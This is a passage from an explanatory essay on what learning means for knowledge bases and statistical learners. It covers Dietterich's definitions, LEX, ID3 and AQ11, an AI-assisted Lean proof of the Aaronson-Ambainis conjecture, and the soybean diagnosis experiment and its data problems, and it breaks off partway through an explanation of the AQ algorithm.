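# Symbolic and Statistical Machine Learning: What It Means for a Knowledge Base to Learn

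## Knowledge bases and statistical learners: the basic ideas

Symbolic artificial intelligence programs work on human-readable statements in a formal language, such as logic. Statistical machine learning programs fit a general pattern to many examples and then apply it to new cases. Symbolic methods dominated research on artificial intelligence from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. Neural networks, the statistical method behind present-day chatbots, are about as old but came into wide use only after 2012.

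Symbolic and statistical researchers mean different things when they say that a machine learns. A symbolic program can gain a piece of knowledge in one step, when somebody types it in. A statistical program usually needs many examples, and it finds a pattern across them that no single example contains.

### A small knowledge base

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules, written in a formal language, which a program can query and reason from. Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, uses a tiny social network as an illustration: Alice smokes, Alice is a friend of Bob, and friends of smokers smoke too. With one more fact, that Bob is a friend of Carol, the knowledge base has four lines:

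```
Smoker(Alice)
Friend(Alice, Bob)
Friend(Bob, Carol)
for every x and y: if Smoker(x) and Friend(x, y), then Smoker(y)
```

Each line is an assertion, a fact or rule that somebody has entered. The first three are facts about named people. The fourth is a rule in which x and y stand for anyone. This rule describes real friendships poorly, but the program does not check whether it is accurate.

A user can tell a knowledge base something or ask it something. *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) characterised knowledge bases entirely by these two operations, leaving aside the data structures inside. Telling adds an assertion, and asking poses a query, which the textbook chapter *Propositional Definite Clauses* defines as a way of asking whether a statement is a logical consequence of the knowledge base.

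A simple lookup answers the query "Smoker(Alice)". "Smoker(Carol)" is not in the store, so the answer has to come from the inference engine, the program that derives further statements from the assertions. One common method works backwards from the query. Carol smokes, according to the rule, if some friend of hers smokes. The third fact lists Bob as a friend, so the engine next tries to derive "Smoker(Bob)". It applies the rule again, to Alice and Bob, finds both required facts in the store, and returns "yes". An engine can also work forwards, deriving first that Bob smokes and then that Carol does, and keep both results for later.

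Either way, the two conclusions were already in the deductive closure, which is everything that follows logically from the assertions, whether or not any program has worked it out. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, takes as an axiom that an agent knows the whole deductive closure of its knowledge. This is an idealisation, since deriving conclusions takes time and memory. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but their deductive closure includes the outcome of perfect play from every position, which would take far too much computation to work out.

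Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, define a statement as following logically from a set of sentences only if it is true under every interpretation of the symbols that makes all those sentences true. So "Fido is a mammal" does not follow from "Fido is a dog" alone, because "Dog" and "Mammal" are unrelated labels to the inference engine until somebody enters the rule that every dog is a mammal.

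The same definition also covers conclusions that are easy to miss. Brachman and Levesque describe a stack of three blocks in which the top one is green, the bottom one is not, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. It follows that a green block sits directly on a block that is not green. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom block, which is not green; if the middle block is not green, the green top block sits on it. An inference engine is sound if it derives only statements that follow, and complete if it can derive all of them.

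A program without a knowledge base can give the same answers as a program that has one. Brachman and Levesque compare two short programs that print the colours of things. The first has a separate line of code for snow, grass and the sky, with the answer written into each line. The second stores the facts that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green, together with a rule that a thing has the colour of what it is made of. Both programs print that grass is green and that the sky is yellow. But only the second has a separate store of statements, which it can also use to explain an answer or list everything white. A person can correct its mistake about the sky by changing one assertion, without changing the code that does the reasoning.

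### The same facts as a semantic network

The three facts about Alice, Bob and Carol also fit in a picture:

```
Smoker <--is a-- Alice --friend of--> Bob --friend of--> Carol
```

This is a semantic network, which *Semantic Networks* (Sowa, 1987) defines as a graph that represents knowledge in patterns of connected nodes and arcs. The people and the category "Smoker" are nodes, and each fact is one labelled arc. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with a neural network, because a person chose every label and can read every arc.

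The rule is harder to draw. Sowa explains that a plain diagram of this sort can express only that certain things exist and that certain relations hold among them. It cannot express "every" or "if". In 1897 the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce solved this problem by adding an oval that negates whatever is inside it. "If P then Q" is equivalent to "not both P and not-Q", so it can be drawn as one oval nested inside another. With these ovals, a network can express whatever the written formulas can, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

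### Learning from a sample

Suppose a gardener wants to know at which temperatures a certain seed will sprout. The gardener tests eight trays, and the seeds sprout at 14, 17, 21 and 26 degrees and fail at 5, 9, 31 and 36. These eight results are the training sample. Every unbroken range of temperatures is a candidate model, which predicts that seeds will sprout inside the range and fail outside it. A model's error is the share of trays it predicts wrongly.

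For problems like this, Dietterich's survey of the field, *Machine Learning*, describes a simple procedure that takes the smallest and largest successful values as the ends of the range. This gives a range of 14 to 26 degrees, with no errors on the sample.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model predicts, because the procedure used those same trays to choose the range. The real test is on new data. Suppose the gardener sets out five more trays, at 12, 16, 23, 28 and 34 degrees, and the seeds sprout at 16, 23 and 28. The model is wrong only about the tray at 28, an error of one in five. Generalisation means going from the sample to cases outside it, and the error on new data measures how well the model does this. A list of the first eight results would also have matched the sample perfectly, but it would have given no prediction for 16 degrees.

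The result at one temperature logically implies nothing about the result at any other. The procedure can generalise beyond the sample only because someone decided in advance to consider only unbroken ranges. In his survey, Dietterich calls such an assumption a bias, which is the standard term, and no learner can generalise without one. The assumption can also be false. If the seeds sprouted in two separate bands of temperature, no single range would be right, however many trays the gardener tried.

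How many examples are enough? The survey gives a bound that takes only a few steps to derive. Call a candidate bad if its error on new cases is greater than some tolerance ε. A bad candidate agrees with one randomly drawn example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. If there are N candidates altogether, the chance that any bad one agrees with the entire sample is at most N(1 − ε)^m. To keep that chance below a small number δ, it is enough to have

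m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

There are 861 possible ranges in whole degrees from 0 to 40. If the gardener wants to be 95% sure of an error below 10%, then ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives 98 trays, so eight are far too few. The guarantee holds only if the chosen range fits the whole sample and the later trays come from the same conditions as the earlier ones, which would no longer be true if the gardener changed seed supplier.

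### Weights and next-word training

A neural network is a much larger set of candidates. It consists of layers of simple units that multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add up the results and pass them on, usually after a further simple operation. Every setting of the weights is a different model. Training usually starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the network's output, measures the error, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 and an input of 3 outputs 6. If the correct answer is 9, the squared error is 9. Raising the weight to 2.2 makes the output 6.6 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. Training a real network repeats such steps a great many times, on up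 to billions of weights at once.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text contains the right answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. After this stage, developers generally train the model further, for instance to follow instructions. To produce text, a program picks a next piece using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Whatever the finished model has of a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" is in its weights, not in a line that states the fact.

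### Form of storage and source of knowledge

The common contrast "symbolic versus statistical" conflates the form in which a system stores its knowledge with the way it acquired that knowledge. Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983) already separated the two in *Machine Learning*, where they classified learning systems first by learning strategy and then by how they represent knowledge.

The knowledge may take the form of readable symbols or weights. A symbolic rule can carry a probability and still be readable. For example, Belle attaches a probability of 4/5 to the rule about Alice, Bob and smoking, so if Alice certainly smokes and is certainly Bob's friend, Bob smokes with probability 4/5.

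A person may tell a system something, or the system may deduce it or generalise it from examples. Deduction does not change the deductive closure, though it can make later answers faster. Whether deduction or being told counts as learning depends on the definition. Generalising is riskier than either. Dietterich's survey gives the example of a program that has two facts about poker, that three jacks beat two queens and that three tens beat two eights. The program generalises that three cards of one rank beat any hand with at most two of a rank. Both facts are true, but the generalisation is false because a flush has five different ranks and beats three of a kind.

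Five well-known systems fall into place as follows.

| Source of the knowledge | Stored as readable symbols | Stored as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Told by people | MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with about 450 rules for diagnosing blood infections | |
| Deduced | Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 theorems of *Principia Mathematica* from axioms | |
| Generalised from examples | ID3, a program that builds a decision tree from cases with known answers | AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks prominent in 2012; language models |

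ID3 is easy to overlook if we picture symbolic systems as MYCIN and statistical ones as language models. It produces a tree of plain questions that anyone can follow, but it builds the tree from examples instead of taking it from an expert. Dietterich's 1986 paper counts ID3 among the programs that go beyond their data, so its rules can fail in the same way as the poker rule, even though they are easy to read. Sowa likewise describes networks that learn from examples by adding and deleting nodes and arcs, and others that learn by changing weights.

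The two cells are empty mostly for practical reasons. Nobody can set billions of weights by hand, but an engineer can do it for a very small network. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5 computes the logical "and".

Language models are in the bottom row even though their training text contains many plain statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", which could be seen as people telling the model facts. Next-word training treats such a statement as text to predict, just as it treats a line from a novel or a false rumour. The statement shifts many weights very slightly, whereas an assertion typed into a knowledge base immediately becomes a premise for every later deduction.

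## A database that is told a new fact

Teaching a program by typing statements into it is an idea from the first years of artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed a program called the advice taker, whose behaviour people would improve "merely by making statements to it". Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the same period, could improve with experience, for example by adjusting the weight it gave to each feature of a position, but it could change only in ways that Samuel had anticipated. McCarthy thought that no existing method could discover something as abstract as "the opposition", a principle of checkers strategy. He argued that to learn such a thing, a program "must first be capable of being told it".

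In McCarthy's example, a traveller sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The advice taker would work from sixteen premises. Some are facts: the traveller is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the same county. Others are general rules. For example, if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z, and a traveller who is in the car can drive it between places in the county. The program would deduce from these that walking to the car makes the drive possible, that the drive ends at the airport, and that the traveller should therefore start by walking to the car.

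An ordinary program instruction works only at the right place in a sequence, so whoever adds one has to know the program. McCarthy expected statements to be easier to add because their effect depends much less on their order or on what the program already contains. The program can also combine each new statement with everything it had before.

The advice taker was only a proposal, and McCarthy hoped to work out more of the method on paper before anyone started programming. He had only a tentative idea of how a program with a large store of facts would find the sixteen it needs for one trip.

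### Socrates and Homer

Later deductive databases, which are knowledge bases with an inference engine, did part of what McCarthy had described. Dietterich's 1986 paper uses one of them, a system called MRS, to ask what learning is. In the notation used above for Alice and Bob, the user begins with two assertions:

```
for every x: if Man(x), then Mortal(x)
Man(Socrates)
```

The user asks whether Socrates is mortal, and MRS returns "yes". For Homer it returns "nil", an empty answer, which Dietterich takes to mean that it doesn't know. The user then enters a third assertion, "Man(Homer)", and asks about Homer again, and MRS returns "yes".

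MRS has gained two statements from one. The user typed "Homer is a man", and MRS combined it with a rule already in the store to derive "Homer is mortal", which the user may never have thought about. If the store had held fifty rules about men, the same assertion would have produced fifty conclusions.

Mistakes spread in the same way. If somebody enters "Man(Zeus)", MRS will answer that Zeus is mortal and draw every other conclusion its rules allow. The deductions are sound, and the only fault is the false premise, which a person can find by reading the store.

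### Two definitions of learning

Did MRS learn anything? When Dietterich wrote, most researchers in the field accepted Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, under which a system learns when it changes in a way that lets it do the same task, or others of the same kind, more efficiently and effectively the next time. Simon called this "only partially satisfactory". One complaint was that the definition requires a task on which to measure the improvement. If nobody ever asks about Homer, the new fact improves nothing, and it is unclear whether MRS has learned.

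Dietterich defined learning as an increase in knowledge, where a system's knowledge includes its whole deductive closure. To apply the test, an observer compares what the system knows at one time, K1, with what it knows at a later time, K2. The system has learned if it meets two conditions:

- For every sentence whose truth or falsity follows from K1, K2 also implies an answer.
- There is at least one further sentence whose truth or falsity follows from K2 and did not follow from K1.

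"Homer is mortal" is a sentence of the second sort, so MRS passes. It would not have passed if the user had typed "Socrates is mortal", because that already followed from the first two assertions. A system that loses an answer fails the first condition, even if it gains another. But an answer may change from true to false, so a system can correct a mistake and still pass if it also gains an answer it did not have.

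The result depends on how we read "nil". Many databases treat whatever they cannot derive as false, just as passengers assume there is no nine o'clock train if the timetable doesn't list one. On that reading, MRS first answered that Homer was not mortal and then that he was. It had an answer about every named person from the start, so the new assertion changes an answer without adding one, and MRS fails the second condition. The stored lines are the same on either reading. Dietterich avoids this result in a later rewriting of the paper, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, by asking only that the later knowledge be different from the earlier, and "preferably larger".

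A system can meet either Simon's definition of learning or Dietterich's without meeting the other. A database that accepts a falsehood about Zeus gains knowledge in Dietterich's sense, since he does not require knowledge to be true, but it does not learn by Simon's definition because it gets worse at answering questions. A program that only becomes faster learns by Simon's definition but not by Dietterich's.

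Dietterich sorts learning programs by whether their knowledge grows and by whether an observer who knows what a program knows, and sees its input, can predict what it will believe next. Dietterich's survey gives the three resulting classes plain names.

| Kind of learning | Deductive closure | Next beliefs predictable from knowledge and input? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up learning | Stays the same | Yes | LEX |
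| Learning by being told | Grows | Yes | MRS |
| Inductive learning | Grows | No | ID3 |

Each class of learning needs its own measure of success. For speed-up learning, the survey proposes measuring the efficiency gained, and for learning by being told, how well the system uses the information it receives. Inductive learning has to be judged by whether its conclusions are correct, which is harder because an inductive learner can never guarantee that they are.

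### Learning that the test cannot detect

LEX was a program that practised symbolic integration, the part of calculus that looks for a formula with a given rate of change. It started with a list of valid steps for rewriting an integral and a problem solver that could try them in every possible order, so given enough time and memory, it could already solve every problem those steps can solve.

Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, works through the integral of 7x². One step moves the constant outside, leaving 7 times the integral of x². The power rule then turns the integral of x² into x³/3, so the answer is 7x³/3 plus a constant. The program, LEX, could also rewrite x² as x times x, which is valid but brings it no closer to a solution. After solving a problem, LEX marked the steps that led to the solution as useful and the others as not useful. It then generalised from these examples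 to produce advice on when to try each step.

Its successor, LEX2, could derive such advice from a single solved problem. It proved that moving the constant outside had been useful, then worked out which features of the problem the proof relied on. The proof did not depend on the constant being 7, so the rule allowed any constant. The exponent could be any number except −1, for which the power rule would divide by zero. LEX2 had therefore deduced a rule that covered infinitely many integrals from what it started with.

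This kind of advice can greatly reduce searching. If ten steps are possible at every stage and a solution takes six steps, there are a million sequences to try. Advice that narrows the ten steps to two leaves 64. With good advice, a program can solve problems within a fixed time limit that it couldn't solve before. But Dietterich's test has no time limit. The same sentences follow from the rules of integration before and after practice, so by that test LEX has learned nothing.

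Speed-up learning of this sort cannot make a correct answer wrong, but it can fail to make the program faster. LEX2 improved at first, then stopped, although it was still acquiring advice. Ellman explains that the advice helped it choose which step to apply to a given expression, but not which of many half-finished expressions to work on, and the second choice had become the bottleneck. Some advice slows the program down. Dietterich's rewritten paper describes a rule, learned from the integral of 5x, that always moves a constant factor outside the integral. Applied to the integral of 0x², the rule leaves the program with an integral of x² to work out, when the whole expression is zero.

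LEX2 is an early case of explanation-based learning, in which a program explains why one example works and then keeps only the features used in the explanation. Ellman illustrates the method with the card game hearts, where players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who has to follow an eight of hearts and holds the queen, seven, four and two. The teacher plays the seven. The student reasons that it is best to lose this trick and to get rid of high cards, and that the seven is the highest heart certain to lose. The explanation doesn't depend on the score, the number of the trick or the teacher's other suits, so the student drops them and learns the general rule that when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is sure to lose. In a later trick, with a ten of spades to follow and the ace, eight and four in hand, the student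 uses the rule to choose the eight.

One example is enough here because the student already knew how the game works. Researchers sometimes praised explanation-based learning for making "justified" generalisations, unlike the leaps made by inductive programs. Dietterich's rewritten paper calls this comparison misguided. The generalisations are justified because they already follow from what the system knows, and a system that needs new knowledge from outside has no such guarantee.

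Dietterich made a similar point about Soar, a general problem-solving program. When Soar cannot decide what to do next, it treats the decision as a new problem and searches for an answer. It then stores the result as a rule that also covers similar situations, so it can skip the search next time. Dietterich compared this process, called chunking, to keeping the results of past calculations for reuse. He argued that chunking by itself provides only speed-up learning, although it can store new facts if the program also accepts input.

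Members of the Soar group replied that the limit depends on what the program starts with. Rosenbloom and Aasman, in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, imagine a system that believes dolphins are fish but can also form statements it doesn't yet believe. Someone then tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The system can explain this if dolphins are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, which gives it a reason to believe that dolphins are mammals. Chunking stores this new belief, so the system's knowledge has grown.

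This is inductive learning, but it doesn't refute Dietterich's main point. Fred's warm blood does not imply that dolphins are mammals, since Fred could be an unusual fish. The system makes the inductive leap when it accepts its explanation, and chunking only records that decision.

### Why an inductive leap is unpredictable

An observer who can read MRS's store and sees a new assertion can work out every answer that MRS could give. ID3, a program that builds a tree of questions from examples, is different. In Dietterich's rewritten paper, a user shows ID3 a small red square labelled pretty. The smallest tree that fits this example has no questions and classifies everything as pretty. The user then shows it a large black square labelled ugly. The tree now needs one question, which could be about either colour or size. ID3 happens to choose colour, so the new tree classifies red things as pretty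 and black things as ugly.

This choice matters for a large red circle, because testing colour classifies it as pretty, while testing size would have classified it as ugly. The two examples support both answers equally, so to predict which one ID3 will give, an observer has to look inside the program at its preference for small trees and its way of breaking ties. These are facts about how the program builds trees and give no evidence about which objects are pretty.

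The program's conclusion would count as a deduction if we said that the program had a hidden premise all along. Dietterich tried this in 1986 with AQ11, another program that generalises from examples. Suppose AQ11 starts out believing that either everything that is big or red is pretty, or everything that is big or black is pretty. A small black object that is not pretty rules out the second possibility, and the first then follows by logic. But every new subject would need a new premise. AQ11 had also produced rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, so we would have to say that it knew something about soybeans before it was given any examples. Dietterich called this absurd. He conjectured, without proof, that no single set of beliefs about the world could replace a preference such as "choose the simplest rule".

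He allowed one exception, which Benjamin Grosof had pointed out to him. If there are finitely many candidate rules, a program can start with the premise that one of them is right and cross out those that conflict with the examples. When only one is left, that rule follows by deduction.

Suppose that one of the 861 whole-degree ranges is correct. After the gardener's first eight seed trays, 25 ranges still fit, because the lower end may be anywhere from 10 to 14 degrees and the upper end anywhere from 26 to 30. In all 25, the seeds sprout between 14 and 26 degrees and fail at 9 or below and at 31 or above, so these conclusions can be deduced. Choosing exactly 14 to 26 as the range goes beyond deduction. Of the five later trays, the results at 16, 23 and 34 degrees could be deduced in advance. The predictions for 12 and 28 were guesses, and the one for 28 was wrong.

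An inductive learner can therefore reach a false conclusion even when all its examples are correct, whereas MRS can do so only if someone has entered a false fact or rule.

### Does every database learn, and do chess masters learn nothing?

Dietterich admits that people do not usually call deductive databases learning systems, and his test is easy to pass. By this test, an address book program learns a telephone number, and an AI agent learns when it saves a new fact in its notes and can look it up later. The test rules out some additions, such as a duplicate or a statement that the database could already derive, but it does not require any evidence for a new fact.

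Dietterich's extreme example is an imaginary program that generates random strings of bits. It tries to read each string as a logical sentence, and adds the sentence to its beliefs if it is consistent with them. In 1986 he counted this as learning, and as proof that a system can gain knowledge without any input. In the rewritten paper he held that knowledge can grow only through input, but he counted a genuine source of randomness as input, so the program still gains knowledge.

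Leslie Valiant's stricter definition of learning, which Dietterich's survey describes, requires enough examples to make the learner's conclusion probably approximately correct, so a lucky guess does not count. The formula that gave the gardener 98 trays comes from this approach. MRS would not qualify, since one typed statement is not a sample. A knowledge base therefore learns from an added fact only in the weak sense that it can now answer more questions, whether or not the answers are true.

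Chess raises the opposite problem. Perfect play is already in the deductive closure of the rules, so a grandmaster who has studied for twenty years would count as having learned nothing about the game, a result Dietterich found "very unsatisfying".

He replies by dividing the grandmaster into two systems. One contains the rules and could, with unlimited time, search every continuation. The other is a large store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The first stays the same through years of study, while the second keeps growing and passes the test. LEX can be divided in the same way. Its store of advice began empty and could recommend steps only after practice. This growth is invisible from outside the whole program, because the program outputs only the solution to an integral, which the problem solver could already have found.

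Whether a system learns therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. Dietterich considers both extremes in the rewritten paper. With a small enough boundary, "any simple memory unit" learns, because its output depends on what somebody has stored in it. If the boundary includes the whole universe, nothing gains knowledge, because nothing can come in from outside.

This answers the objection about the chess master, but it means that "does it learn?" is an incomplete question until the asker specifies the system and which of its outputs they are watching. For most purposes the choice is not hard. A chess opponent faces a player who has a few minutes to think, so the game depends on what the player can recognise in that time.

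The survey mentions another solution, which is to count only explicit beliefs. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern distinguished these from the implicit beliefs that follow from them. A program's explicit beliefs might be the statements it has stored, or those it can work out within a fixed time. By this definition, the grandmaster and LEX both learn. But so does any program that a compiler has made faster, so the definition no longer distinguishes running faster from adopting a new rule.

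### A theorem added to a library of proofs

Mathematics is a purer case than chess. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel checks each proof and accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unlike most knowledge bases, a library of these theorems can add only what is already in its deductive closure. By Dietterich's test, the library therefore never learns anything from a new theorem, however surprising it is.

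In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run. The Lean kernel then checked a formal version of the proof.

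The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the value tends to change when that variable flips. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d, regardless of the number of variables. The new proof gives a lower bound of roughly 1/d⁶.

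Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis cared about this because of what it implies for quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the input. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat with what is left. Once no influential bit remains, the polynomial is almost constant, and its value gives the answer. The conjecture implies that on most inputs the number of reads this takes is at most some fixed power of T, and so that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary ones.

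Aaronson and Ambainis had proved this implication when they posed the conjecture in 2009. For seventeen years mathematicians had the rule "if the conjecture is true, then quantum computers have this limit", but no proof of the conjecture. When the proof arrived, the limit followed in one step, just as Homer's mortality followed once MRS had the fact that he was a man.

Nothing in the first two assertions implied that Homer was a man, whereas the axioms of mathematics already implied the conjecture. Adding the theorem to a library is speed-up learning, because later proofs can cite it without repeating the work. But people still seem to have learned something from the proof. Specialists had built research programmes around the conjecture, and Aaronson had written in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to contain an error.

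Dietterich's reply about the chess master applies here too. If the system consists of the axioms and unlimited time for proof, it has gained nothing, but if it consists of the theorems that mathematicians have established and can use, it has gained a new theorem and everything that follows easily from it. People have also learned facts that no axiom implies, such as that somebody has found a proof and that Lean has accepted it.

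Facts of that kind convinced Aaronson. On 8 November 2026 he wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because there was a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. He had learned the theorem by being told it, though he had much better grounds for accepting it than MRS had for accepting anything its user typed.

The case also shows that Dietterich's test can be impossible to apply when a fact is added. Suppose that in 2019 someone had trusted the faulty proof and added the conjecture to a library as an axiom. We now know that this would have left the deductive closure unchanged. If the conjecture had been false, the library would have contained a contradiction, from which every statement follows. In 2019 nobody could tell which would happen. The question is trivial for the three lines about Socrates and Homer, but in a rich enough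 knowledge base it can be as hard as any open problem in mathematics. There is also no general method for answering it, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given premises.

People can also learn that a theorem is true long before they learn why. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some of them with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford soon wrote a readable exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Someone who works through it learns the same theorem that the certificate had already verified, but may also learn a method to try on other problems, much as LEX2 did from a single integral.

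## Soybean diagnosis: rules from an expert and rules from examples

MRS gained a fact when somebody typed it in, and ID3 drew a general rule from labelled examples. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky compared these two ways of learning on the task of diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from what plant pathologists told them, and a program called AQ11 produced another set from plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. They tested both sets on the same new cases.

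An expert system is a program that gives advice by reasoning from an expert's rules. *An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications* (Metfessel and O'Rorke, 1990) describes how programmers could spend months interviewing an expert to obtain those rules, partly because experts know much that they cannot put into words. But experts can still diagnose plants without stating their rules, and a program can learn from those diagnoses.

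### Describing a plant

The experiment used 35 descriptors, each with a short list of possible values, which *Large Soybean Database* (1988) lists in full. Some describe the field, such as the month, the rainfall and whether soybeans grew there the year before. Others describe the leaves, stem, pods, seeds and roots. The descriptor for leaf mildew, for example, has three possible values: absent, on the upper surface, or on the lower surface. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain that they chose descriptors a grower could judge without a microscope.

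The values can be combined into about 1.2 quadrillion descriptions, although many are impossible, such as those with spots on normal leaves. AQ11 learned from 290 cases of 15 diseases. Four common diseases had 40 cases each, two had 20 each, and the other nine had 10 each.

### A rule from the pathologists

In plain words, the pathologists' rule for powdery mildew is:

```
Main signs (80% of the score):
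    the month is August or September
    the leaves are abnormal
    mildew grows on the upper surface of the leaves
Supporting signs (20% of the score):
    rainfall is below normal
    the temperature is normal or above
Diagnosis: powdery mildew
```

A plant does not have to meet every condition. The program scores each condition between 0 and 1, averages the scores within each group and then applies the weights. Suppose a grower reports abnormal leaves in August, with mildew on the upper surface and normal rainfall and temperature. All the main signs are present but only one of the two supporting signs is, so the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

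The rule for downy mildew scores 0.79 on other details of the same plant, such as damage across the whole field. The program drops any disease that scores below 0.65 and lists those within 0.2 of the best, so it suggests powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, powdery mildew would score 0.64 and drop out, while downy mildew would score 0.9. Michalski and colleagues warn that these scores measure how well a plant matches a rule and are not probabilities that the diagnosis is correct.

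An expert can give a program a rule in one statement, without examples, however many plants the rule covers. If the rule is wrong, the program repeats the expert's mistake. The researchers could also have introduced mistakes here, since they translated the pathologists' descriptions into formal conditions and assumed the 80/20 split themselves.

### A rule from the cases

AQ11's rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives:

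```
Either:
    the plant stand and plant height are normal
    rainfall is normal or above
    the damage is minor
    the leaf spots have no yellow halos
    the seeds are abnormal and discoloured, but of normal size
Or:
    the leaves are normal
    the seeds are abnormal, but of normal size
Diagnosis: purple seed stain
```

The program averages the scores of the conditions within each alternative and combines the two averages, a and b, as a + b − ab. Averages of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.8.

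This rule is as readable as the one for powdery mildew, but a pathologist would probably not have written it, because its second alternative leaves out the purple stain that gives the disease its name. AQ11 only had to separate purple seed stain from the other diseases in its sample, and for some cases normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size were enough. The rule would also match a new disease that spoiled the seeds in some other way.

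### The results on 340 new cases

The 1983 article describes a system that had grown to 41 descriptors and 17 diseases. It gives these results for 340 test cases, the same number as in the 1980 experiment:

| | Rules from pathologists | Rules from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere in the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
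| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules ranked the correct disease first in 332 cases, and the pathologists' rules did so in 244. Most of the difference was in the ranking, since the pathologists' rules nearly always included the correct disease in a list of about three.

The researchers experimented with each set of rules separately to choose its cut-off score and its method of combining scores. If they ran these experiments on the 340 test cases, both sets would look better than they are.

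The experiment showed that the rules AQ11 induced from the pathologists' diagnoses matched expert diagnoses better than the rules the pathologists stated themselves. This does not mean that AQ11 was better at diagnosis than the pathologists.

In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) compared a successor program with doctors' actual decisions. For each task, they trained the program on 70% of the patient records and tested it on the rest. It was 66% accurate in predicting whether breast cancer would return, against 64% for five specialists, and 39% accurate in identifying where a cancer had started, against 42% for four cancer specialists. These tasks are different and harder, but neither showed the large gap found in the soybean experiment.

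### Trouble with the data

In 1990 Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to check some of the soybean results by hand on the public version of the data. She could not reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) contains her letters and notes.

She also found records that described impossible plants. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as normal but also as lodged, or fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Another 39 records gave a canker colour for plants with no stem cankers.

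For phyllosticta leaf spot, the two sets of rules contradicted each other. The pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, and AQ11's required normal or low rainfall. Of the ten cases in the public test data, four had low rainfall and six had normal rainfall, which fit AQ11's rule. But Michalski's group then sent Edwards another file, in which nine cases had normal rainfall and eight had high rainfall. She could not tell whether the pathologists' rule or the public data was wrong. If the public data was wrong and the training cases had the same error, AQ11 had turned a recording error into a general rule.

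Edwards ran the pathologists' rules with a different scoring method. Averaged across the 15 diseases, the suggestions included the correct disease in about 83% of cases, compared with 96.9% in the 1983 article. Correcting the impossible plants changed her average by only 0.1 percentage points, so they do not explain the difference.

The new file was not the original either, because it had 50 descriptors and exactly 17 cases of each disease. In a message preserved in Mooney (1990), Raymond Mooney wrote that he believed the public version was the one from the 1980 experiment. Bloedorn wrote that the original was different and was at George Mason University.

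The evidence for the induced rules is stronger because a learning program other than AQ11 also scored highly. *Large Soybean Database* records that Ming Tan and Larry Eshelman reached 97.1% with another program in 1988, also using 290 training and 340 test cases. The 71.8% for the pathologists' rules has no such independent support.

### How AQ goes beyond its examples

AQ11 uses a method called the AQ algorithm, which Dietterich explains with three toy objects:

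| Object | Size | Colour | Shape | Pretty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Red | Square | Yes |
| B | Big | Black | Circle | Yes |
| C | Small | Black | Circle | No |

AQ looks for a rule that covers every pretty object and no others. The rule may have several alternatives, as the one for purple seed stain does.

1. AQ picks a pretty object as a starting point, say A.
2. It finds the most general descriptions that fit A but not C. "Small" fails because C is also small, but "red" and "square" both work.
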